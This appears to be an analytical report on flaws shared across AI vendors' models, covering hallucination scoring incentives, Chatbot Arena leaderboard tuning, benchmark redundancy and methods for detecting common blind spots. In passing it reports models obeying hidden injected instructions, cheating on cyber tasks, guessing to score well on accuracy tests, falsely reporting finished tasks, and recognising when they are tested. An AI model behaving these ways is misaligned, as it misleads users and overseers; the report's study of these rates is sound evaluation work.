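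Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated queries are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to one question share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. They reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models, using only pairs that answered the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported therefore comes from answering the same question.

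Some of the effect remains, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, of which 20% to 32% did. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this figure is not typical.

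Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but abandoned it because they suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model to write their responses.

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a larger test, in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies for everyday advice and collected 127,918 answers. When asked for a book that would change the user's life, the models named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. When asked what to study, they chose computer science in 90% of answers. Of the answers that named a place to put $10,000, 98% named an index fund. Another person's recount of Collier's published data gave slightly different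 figures but the same pattern. Collier ran the models without a system prompt (a vendor's or firm's standing instructions) or any memory of the user, so answers may vary more in a product that has information about its customer.

Whether it is a flaw for models to give many people the same answer depends on the question. An index fund is sensible advice for many people, and it doesn't become worse because others receive it. But the name of a new product loses value each time someone else uses it. In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) gave ten naming briefs to 19 models in 505 runs, and nine of the models agreed on names such as Ledgerly. Developers created 803 projects called Ledgerly on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026, up from 10. Schipper named a word game Glyphfall in February and later found fifteen projects with that name. Two of their developers said that an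 AI had suggested it. A user who asks a second vendor's model whether the first one's suggestion is original may well get the same name back.

Vendors differ somewhat. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026), a test by the developer of a small web tool, asked 12 models for their top three in various categories and scored each model's agreement with the consensus of the other eleven, with 1 meaning full agreement. DeepSeek scored 0.59 and Claude Haiku 0.32, so a user who wants an unusual suggestion has some reason to choose Claude Haiku. But the developer found that the unusual answers were more often interesting than better.

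Users can do more by changing the question than by changing the vendor. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses varied more when the prompt asked for an unexpected metaphor or told the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the strongest versions of these prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% of the responses they could classify to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Collier found that models told to avoid the obvious answer gave everyone the same second answer. The advice changed when the prompt included details that only the user could supply, or a random number to choose with.

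### Where a change of vendor helps

The table below sorts the tests by the three cases set out at the start. The fourth column shows how much a buyer reduces the flaw by switching from the worst model tested to the best, calculated as 1 − (lowest rate ÷ highest rate).

| Behaviour | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Removed by moving from worst to best | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these tests found one | – | – | – | One vendor only |
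| Obeying hidden instructions | 0.5% | 8.5% | 94% | Shared, unequal |
| Guessing when the answer is unknown | 4% | 59% | 93% | Shared, unequal |
| Cheating on cyber tasks | 7.8% | 14.1% | 45% | Shared, unequal |
| Changing an answer when the user objects | 56.7% | 62.5% | 9% | Shared, similar |
| Giving the most common answer to an open question | 73% to 98% across 65 models, by question | – | Unknown | Shared, probably similar |

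The first row is empty partly because researchers build tests for several vendors' models when they already suspect that a fault is widespread. A fault in only one vendor's product is more likely to appear in a customer's complaint or a news story, so the table does not show that such faults are rare.

For guessing and hidden instructions, comparison works much as Zuckerberg supposes. The models share these faults, but a buyer can avoid most of the problem by comparing published rates, and a vendor with a high rate can see from its rivals that a lower one is possible. Switching vendors cannot remove the remaining 4% or 0.5%. Cheating is an intermediate case, where the better vendor's customers still face more than half of the worst model's rate.

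Changing vendor barely affects how readily a model changes its answer. A buyer who tried ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might have concluded that all AI models behave this way. A new test would be needed to show whether any current model does much better. The sameness of advice also needs a new test, because the evidence is a combined figure for all the models and could hide a vendor whose models answer differently.

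No vendor had the lowest rate in every test, so a buyer who chooses by one rate may accept a worse one elsewhere. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates of cheating and of obeying hidden instructions, but Claude Opus 5.5 had a guessing rate of 50%, compared with 4% and 11% for Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, did worst on hidden instructions. A law firm, for example, might want an agent that reads opposing parties' documents and also answers questions about case law. The first job calls for resistance to hidden instructions and the second for a low guessing rate, and these results favour a different vendor for each.

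The rates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several newer models since AISI's tests, and the competition on hidden instructions used even older models. A buyer in December 2026 can look up the guessing rate of nearly any leading model, because Artificial Analysis tests new models as they appear. But independent cheating rates are available only for models that their vendors have already replaced.

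## Shared tests, rankings and training data as causes of similar behaviour

Vendors use benchmark scores while they build a model. A team usually finishes training with several candidate versions and has to pick one. If rival teams pick by the same scores, their models can become more alike even if no team has seen another's data or code.

### How choosing by score changes a model

Suppose a vendor trains ten versions of a model that differ slightly in many traits, scores them all on a leaderboard and releases the top one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If answer length and score also have a correlation of 0.5, the released version's answers will be about 0.77 standard deviations longer than average (0.5 × 1.54), even though the vendor did not try to make them longer.

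The next model starts from the released one, and the process repeats. Other vendors that use the leaderboard push their models in the same direction, so traits that lower the score become rarer in all of these vendors' models.

Choosing the version of a model with the highest score does not systematically change traits unrelated to the score. For example, how carefully a model guards a customer's address may not affect its ranking, so the top-scoring version will be average in this respect, apart from chance variation. Over several rounds of selection such a trait drifts, and vendors may come to differ. But if every vendor started with the same fault of this kind, choosing by score does nothing to remove it.

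### When a guess costs nothing

Researchers have worked out this mechanism most fully for guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute guessing partly to how benchmarks award points. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever p is above zero.

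Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the tester wants a model to have before it answers. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by (1 − t) leaves p − t, so answering gives a positive average score only when p exceeds t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5 and 3 points when t = 0.75, though the 2025 paper misprints the 3 as 2. The table shows the average score from answering at three levels of confidence. "I don't know" always scores 0.

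| Cost of a wrong answer | 30% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most benchmarks) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 (t = 0.9) | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, AI graders score responses on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that does not help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains invented facts. Google and OpenAI have both published their models' results on several of the ten, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, so both companies had the same reason to prefer a model that guesses.

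*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

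Scoring explains why vendors keep a model that guesses, but the guessing begins in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model will invent facts at a rate at least close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that facts follow no pattern, so a missing one can't be inferred from the others, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors. Because vendors draw on the same public web, a birthday that is rare in one vendor's training text is probably rare in the others', and their models will tend to lack the same facts.

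Chatbots from different vendors can still invent different answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked three vendors' chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT gave a statistical term, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, but a buyer who compared them would have seen that they disagreed.

### A fix that lowers the score

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a vendor from fixing the problem. They added a simple check to one leading model from each of four vendors. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined to answer.

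| Model | Right answers, no check | Right answers, with check | Net score, no check | Net score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check improved the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) but reduced accuracy for all four models, so a vendor's decision to adopt it would depend on which of the two measures the vendor used.

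The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The check now helped at every penalty, including zero, where the model used its two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining. Stating the penalty made models abstain more often, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the check still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

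This experiment changed the scoring and the instructions given to finished models. It did not change how any vendor trains or selects its models, so the last step of the argument, that vendors give up honest models to rank higher on accuracy, is an inference. OpenAI's researchers are well placed to know how such decisions are made, but they also work for a company that benefits if people blame the tests. Vendors must be able to resist the pressure from accuracy rankings, since Google cut its models' guessing rate drastically while accuracy benchmarks were still in common use. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users seldom state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model that does well with an open rubric may still guess too much in ordinary use.

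### Tuning a model to Chatbot Arena

Users' votes can influence models in the same way as answer keys. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), so a model with strength 3 should win three out of four votes against a model with strength 1.

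Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some vendors tested many unreleased versions on the Arena under false names and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions this way in the month before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The best of 27 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so testing 27 versions pushes a vendor's model further towards the voters' tastes than testing ten.

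They also found that vendors received very different amounts of data about those tastes. OpenAI received about 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google about 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. The data are useful partly because users' prompts recur. Of the prompts Singh and colleagues saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained one small model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge.

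| Share of training examples from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell slightly. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers changed only one part of the training. It shows that a vendor can fit a model much more closely to one group of users' preferences without making it more knowledgeable. Singh and colleagues did not test whether two vendors that both do this end up with more similar models, though that seems very likely. The unequal access they found should limit the similarity, because a vendor that sees few Arena prompts cannot tune its model to them as closely.

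Arena users are also an unrepresentative sample. Singh and colleagues note that a released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

### The operators' reply, and the rules since

Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a vendor that competes on the Arena. LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also objected that the tuning experiment used an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts, which it considered a poor substitute for human voters.

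The sharpest dispute was over how much a vendor gains by publishing only its best result. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but gave two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of contests, and a 100-point lead 64%.

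In a live trial, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on LMArena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that a gap of this size is ordinary noise, so a buyer should not read much into a difference of a few places.

LMArena's and the paper's figures for open models were closer than the dispute suggested. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the Arena's contests and that the paper had wrongly counted far fewer. But the paper's figures for models with downloadable weights (29.7%) and fully open-source models (8.9%) add up to 38.6%.

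LMArena's main defence was that new votes soon correct a lucky score. New votes do correct for luck, but not for a vendor deliberately choosing the version that Arena users like best. LMArena regards this choice as a benefit, writing that the Arena "helps providers identify their best models". Whether it benefits a buyer depends on how closely the Arena's users resemble that buyer.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in the Arena was different from the one it released to the public. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. They then added the public version to the Arena. Willison also criticised the operators' first reply to Singh and colleagues for not addressing what he saw as the main problem,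 that vendors could enter dozens of versions and quietly withdraw all but the best.

Arena's policy in force at the end of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets vendors test several versions of an unreleased model and withdraw any of them, with no fixed limit. Arena, as the organisation now calls itself, has started publishing a list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for, and marking the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It still gives vendors the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

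LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 private tests of unreleased models, compared with just over 400 public models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Vendors and other firms buy detailed analyses based on Arena users' feedback, so rival vendors are paying for advice drawn from the same group of people.

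### How little the usual benchmarks measure

A vendor that distrusts one leaderboard can average many benchmarks, but many of them measure nearly the same thing. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, estimated how many independent abilities a set of benchmarks captures. The calculation starts from the correlations between models' scores on k benchmarks and finds the eigenvalues λ of that table of correlations, which show how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The effective number of dimensions is then

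d = k² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²).

For two benchmarks whose scores have correlation r, the effective number of dimensions reduces to 2/(1 + r²). Two uncorrelated benchmarks count as 2 dimensions. If the correlation is 0.9, they count as about 1.1, so the second benchmark adds almost no information.

| Collection | Benchmarks | Dimensions, all models | Dimensions, top half of models |
|---|---|---|---|
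| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| The same, plus six older benchmarks | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |
| Epoch AI's data on leading models | 31 | 7.12 | 5.71 |

Most of the variation in scores across all models comes from strong models doing well at everything and weak ones doing badly. Other differences are clearer among the better models, but even there 12 benchmarks give only about as much information as five independent ones would. The LiveBench figure for the top half is based on only 19 models.

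Wang also split the 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the two sets put different models in first place, and on average almost three of the top five models differed. A vendor could therefore rank first or lower depending on which half it published. The practical advice is to treat the top models as a group instead of ranking them, and to add benchmarks that differ from the existing ones. Wang estimated that seven of the 12 benchmarks were enough to cover 90% of what the whole set measured.

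The low numbers fit the selection argument, since vendors that compete on these benchmarks all try to improve the same few abilities and let other traits change without direction. They do not prove it, because the same pattern would appear if a general ability explained success at mathematics, coding and factual questions. In that case the benchmarks would be redundant but not misleading. The 12 benchmarks also include no tests of safety or of users' preferences.

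Wang's method identifies dimensions from variation between models, so a flaw that all of them have to the same degree does not count as one.

### Shared data and shared base models

Models could also resemble each other because vendors build them from the same materials. Bommasani and colleagues called this the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems that share training data or an underlying model will fail the same people more often. They measured shared failures by dividing the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if their failures were independent.

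Hard cases can also raise this ratio, but Bommasani and colleagues compared systems that shared data with systems that did not, on the same prediction tasks, so difficulty alone can't explain a difference between them. Sharing data reliably raised the ratio on three datasets that researchers use to study fairness. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compared only group averages could have missed some of it.

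The mixed results for a common base model came from adapting two models, CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text, to several tasks. Training only a final layer on top of the fixed base model consistently led to more shared failures than adjusting the whole network.

This matters for buyers whose suppliers build on one vendor's model, because a supplier that changes the model little is likely to keep more of its faults. It is weaker evidence about the main vendors, which train their own base models on text collections that overlap but are not identical. Their models are also far larger than any in these experiments. A direct test would train several large models that differ in only one ingredient, which few organisations besides the vendors could afford. The regressions that linked error overlap to company and architecture cannot replace such a test, because they compared existing models that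 differed in many ways at once.

### Copied outputs and similar feedback

A developer can also train one model, the student, to reproduce a strong model's responses to many prompts. This method is called distillation, and the strong model is called the teacher. The student picks up the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge. It also picks up habits such as guessing, because a teacher that guesses instead of answering "I don't know" provides no examples of that answer. GPT4All, a chatbot trained in 2023 on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, is an early example.

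Two vendors that train their models on the outputs of the same model, a practice called distillation, could make the same mistakes even if they had no web text in common. Vendors rarely publish a full account of their training data, so outsiders can only infer how much of the overlap among leading models comes from distillation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong. Distillation could explain this, but so could a common base model, and comparing their answers can't show which happened.

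Shared suppliers are another plausible cause. Vendors hire outside firms to write and rate sample answers, and some of these firms work for several vendors. If a firm's raters like a certain style, several vendors' models will learn it. The Arena tuning experiment makes this cause credible because it shows that a change in training examples can alter a model substantially. However, it did not compare vendors that share a supplier with vendors that don't.

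Feedback methods can make models alike even if each vendor hires its own raters, because people tend to reward flattery, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues found. Kalai and colleagues note that AI judges also make errors, sometimes marking long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. This would teach a model to write at length when it is wrong. These links are plausible, but the experiments described here did not test them by varying the feedback method across vendors.

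Similar methods can also remove a flaw from every vendor's products. Kalai and colleagues credit training on human feedback with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models had learned from web text. Some shared flaws come from how models process text. Language models read words in fragments, not letters, and in 2025 DeepSeek-V3, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got it right by spelling the word out first, which required no change to the web data.

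The way models' errors resemble each other gives some hint of the cause. When models choose the same wrong answer, the cause is more likely to be content, such as a false statement in web text, a common teacher or a misleading question. When they all guess but invent different things, as with "PGGB", scoring and feedback are more likely causes. Both can also contribute, as when models learn a popular falsehood and accuracy scoring penalizes a wrong answer no more than declining to answer.

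### When a new test drives vendors apart

If training for the same score helps to make models alike, training for different scores could make them differ. Suppose three vendors' models have the same knowledge. On a test of 100 questions, each is certain of 60 answers, all correct, 60% confident on another 20, and 20% confident on the last 20. One vendor trains its model for accuracy, so the model always answers. The second trains for a test that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, and the third for a test that deducts 3.

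| Model trained for | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76 | 24 | 0 | **76** | 52 | 4 |
| 1-point penalty | 72 | 8 | 20 | 72 | **64** | 48 |
| 3-point penalty | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | **60** |

Each model scores highest on the test its vendor trained it for. If all three vendors had trained for accuracy, their models would have been identical, and buyers could not have avoided the 24 wrong answers by switching. Because the vendors trained for different tests, a hospital can pick the third model and a student looking for ideas can pick the first.

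Google's guessing rate has fallen sharply since Artificial Analysis launched its test, which penalises wrong answers, while OpenAI's remains high. The test may have contributed to Google's drop, but Google may have had other reasons to guess less, such as complaints from customers.

The difference between vendors would shrink again if they all adopted the same penalty for wrong answers, and buyers would have less choice but a better product. Kalai and colleagues observe that when a test doesn't state its penalty, no single model is best for every penalty, which leaves vendors room to differ. If each question states the penalty, one model can adjust its answers and be best in every case. A buyer who sometimes wants caution and sometimes boldness would then need only one vendor, as long as the buyer specifies which.

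Arena has also begun ranking models on their conduct. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, its alignment ranking measures how often models take actions that the user did not request, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models came near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The public score gives vendors a reason to improve on these three behaviours, but not to fix misconduct that it doesn't cover. When it announced its latest funding, Arena argued that a fixed benchmark stops working once a model recognises that it is taking a test. A vendor that trains against a fixed test of conduct could run into the same problem.

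## Methods for finding a flaw when no vendor is free of it

Buyers often ask one vendor's model to check another's work. This is cheap and catches many mistakes, but the second model tends to miss the faults it shares with the first. Capture-recapture, a calculation ecologists use to estimate animal populations, shows how misleading such a check can be.

### Two checkers with the same blind spots

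Suppose two checkers go through the same contract separately. One finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 20 faults are on both lists, so together they have found 50. The second checker found 20 of the first one's 40, which is half. If it also found half of all the faults in the contract, there are 60 in total, and 10 of them are on neither list. In general,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faults each checker found and m is the number that both found. Ecologists call this capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch carries a mark. Software engineers use the same formula to estimate how many bugs a review has missed.

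The formula assumes that the checkers work independently. If they share blind spots, they find mostly the same faults, so m is too large and the estimate too low. The table shows the formula's estimates for a contract that really has 100 faults.

| Checkers | First finds | Second finds | Both find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| Shared blind spots | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
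| Shared blind spots, but more skilled | 92 | 92 | 89 | 95 |
| Looking for different kinds of fault | 40 | 30 | 5 | 240 |

The third row uses the overlap that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models. Each model erred on about 8 questions in 100, and they failed together on about 5. Those models were judging responses, not looking for faults in a document. But checkers with the same overlap would find 95 of a contract's 100 faults, and the formula would estimate the total at 95. The buyer would conclude that the review was complete, although 5 faults remained.

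With a third checker, an analyst can test whether any two of them agree more than they would if their findings were independent. A fault that all three miss still won't be on any of their lists, and asking the models to vote as a panel won't reveal it either.

A buyer can plant faults and count how many a checker misses. If the checker finds 15 of 20 planted faults, it probably finds about three quarters of similar faults. Zinner's study of planted errors used this method. The weakness is that people plant the faults they can think of, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

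### Marking against answers from outside the market

A tester who has an answer key can find shared flaws by giving several vendors' models the same questions, marking the answers, and listing the questions that every model got wrong. Any shared flaw that the questions cover will show up in that list, along with questions that were too hard and questions whose answer in the key is wrong.

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on cancer care. They turned guidelines from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network into 1,586 questions about what a doctor should do next, and drew another 419 from published reports on individual patients with colorectal cancer. A program marked the answers by fixed rules, without a language model.

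No model correctly answered 845 of the 2,005 questions, or 42%. All nine were right on only 78.

The choice of vendor mattered, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 37% of the guideline questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 16%. But even a hospital that always knew which model to use for each question would have had correct answers to only 58% of the whole set. The failures were also concentrated in certain kinds of question. (The table leaves out a kind with only three questions.)

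| What the model had to do | Questions | No model right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the patient to another section of the same guideline | 136 | 105 | 77% |
| Recommend treatment for a patient in a published report | 419 | 278 | 66% |
| Choose the right pathway before deciding anything else | 110 | 71 | 65% |
| Notice that information is missing and ask for it | 348 | 165 | 47% |
| Name the evidence that would settle which pathway applies | 69 | 24 | 35% |
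| Choose among treatments that the guideline permits | 920 | 200 | 22% |

When breast cancer spreads to a patient's brain, the doctor has to switch from the section of the rules on drug treatment to the one on the brain. Models often failed to make switches like this, though they did much better at choosing a treatment within the right section. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but misjudge which set of rules applies. They also think more training data is unlikely to fix this, but they did not train any models to test it.

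### Checking the key and the marking

Hard tests often have mistakes in their answer keys, which can look like flaws that all vendors share. *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions that require expert knowledge. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible.

Mistakes in the answer key are also concentrated in the list of questions that every model missed. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 30, and every model really fails another 30. If no model happens to give any of the key's wrong answers, the list has 60 questions, and half of them are the tester's own mistakes. Testers should therefore have experts check the key for those questions before blaming the models.

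Zhang and colleagues checked the answer key this way for 80 of their 845 questions. Two oncologists who had not seen the models' answers agreed that the key was wrong on 2 of the 80, and at least one of them judged it wrong on 3. With a sample of that size, the true share of questions with a wrong key could be as high as about 10%. Even then, the share of guideline questions that no model solved would fall only from 36% to about 32%. The check was a useful precaution, partly because a language model from ByteDance, a Chinese company, had helped turn the guidelines into questions.

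The 419 questions from patient reports are much weaker evidence, and only 3 of them were in the oncologists' sample. Their answer key was the treatment that each patient's doctors gave. Journals prefer to publish unusual cases, so a model that recommended the standard treatment could be marked wrong.

The marking rules raise a bigger doubt. Answers could be marked correct, partly correct or incorrect. All nine models were partly correct on 481 of the 845 questions, and all were incorrect on only nine. Zhang and colleagues treated partly correct answers as failures because those answers averaged 0.09 out of 1 for content. But for many questions the program compared the answer's wording with the guideline's, so it could undervalue a good answer that used different words.

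Two other oncologists reviewed a sample of the program's marks. One agreed with 97% of its "partly correct" verdicts and the other with 91%. They disagreed on three of the 25 answers that both reviewed, and each time one of them thought a partly correct answer deserved full marks. If 3% to 9% of the answers marked partly correct were really correct, and the errors were independent, a question with nine such answers would have a 22% to 57% chance of including at least one correct answer. That range is probably too high, because most of these answers scored close to zero. A test that counts only questions on which all nine models failed needs very accurate marking, because one wrong verdict can add a question to the count.

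An answer key also goes out of date when the guidelines change. Zhang and colleagues published the software that generates their questions so that others can rebuild the test from each new edition of the guidelines.

### Tasks that people find easy

An answer key can show that every model is wrong, but not whether a better model could be right. The models' own results can't show this either, as the attempts to adjust for question difficulty made clear. Evidence that people can do the task helps, because it shows that the task is possible and the question makes sense.

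*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, tested 18 models from leading vendors on tasks that most people can do. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Reviewers kept a question only if it was simple to explain, people could solve it without special knowledge, and it would seem absurd for a leading model to fail it.

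The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then measured reliability by grouping the 544 questions into families of four similar ones and requiring correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants. On that stricter score, the top five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

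The top five models are within about 2 percentage points of each other on the usual score but 12 points apart on the stricter one, which gives buyers more to compare. Even the best model fails about one family in 13, so buyers can't avoid these failures by choosing a different vendor. Mistakes in reading pictures made up 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

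The exam overstates how often models fail on simple tasks in general, because the researchers included an original question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam may also miss flaws that nobody has noticed, because the researchers chose its categories by looking at mistakes that people had already shared on social media.

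### The outline of a cat

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University applied the method to a much larger group of systems. In a study in the journal *iScience*, they compared people with more than 200 image-recognition networks of many designs, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a report in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, such as cats and cars. They turned some into black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but destroyed its outline.

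When only the outline was available, every network did worse than the people. The researchers think this is because networks rely on local detail and texture, while people rely mainly on overall shape.

Comparing the 200 networks with each other would have shown which ones handled silhouettes best, but not that all of them were poor at it. These were research networks that name the object in a picture, not vendors' chatbots, but chatbots show signs of a similar weakness. Researchers at the University of Auckland gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical vision tests, according to Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026). The products recognised objects very well but were bad at comparing the lengths of lines or the shapes of unfamiliar objects.

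Comparing AI models with people can mislead if they don't take the same test. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, people correctly classified objects by shape in 87% of trials, compared with 35% for five leading networks. But the researchers told the people to go by shape, while they showed the networks pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture and recorded how much probability each network gave to each object. They argue that this difference can't explain the gap, because the networks got only 61% even when either shape or texture counted as correct.

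Comparing models with people also cannot reveal a mistake that people make themselves, and nobody can supply a baseline for tasks where models already do better than any available person.

### Checks that need no answer key

A tester can find some errors without knowing the right answers, by changing a question in a way that should not change its answer. The tester might reword the question, shuffle the options, or replace one patient's name with another. If the answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

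The tester can also ask two questions whose answers constrain each other. For example, the probabilities that a shipment will arrive on time and that it won't should add up to 100%. A model that gives 70% for the first and 45% for the second has made a mistake, whatever happens to the shipment.

Asking a model several versions of a question that has one right answer gives a minimum error rate. If the model answers m versions and its most common answer appears g times, at least m − g of the answers are wrong. Suppose a firm sends a model 200 such questions, each in two wordings, and 30 pairs of answers disagree. At least 30 of the 400 answers, or 7.5%, are wrong. The firm needs only one vendor for this check, but running the same questions on several vendors' products will show whether all of them answer inconsistently.

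Researchers at Apple ran a well-known test of this kind in 2024. They took school arithmetic problems and added remarks that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for all the leading models they tested, by up to 65%. Those models are old, but the test is easy to repeat on new ones with other problems.

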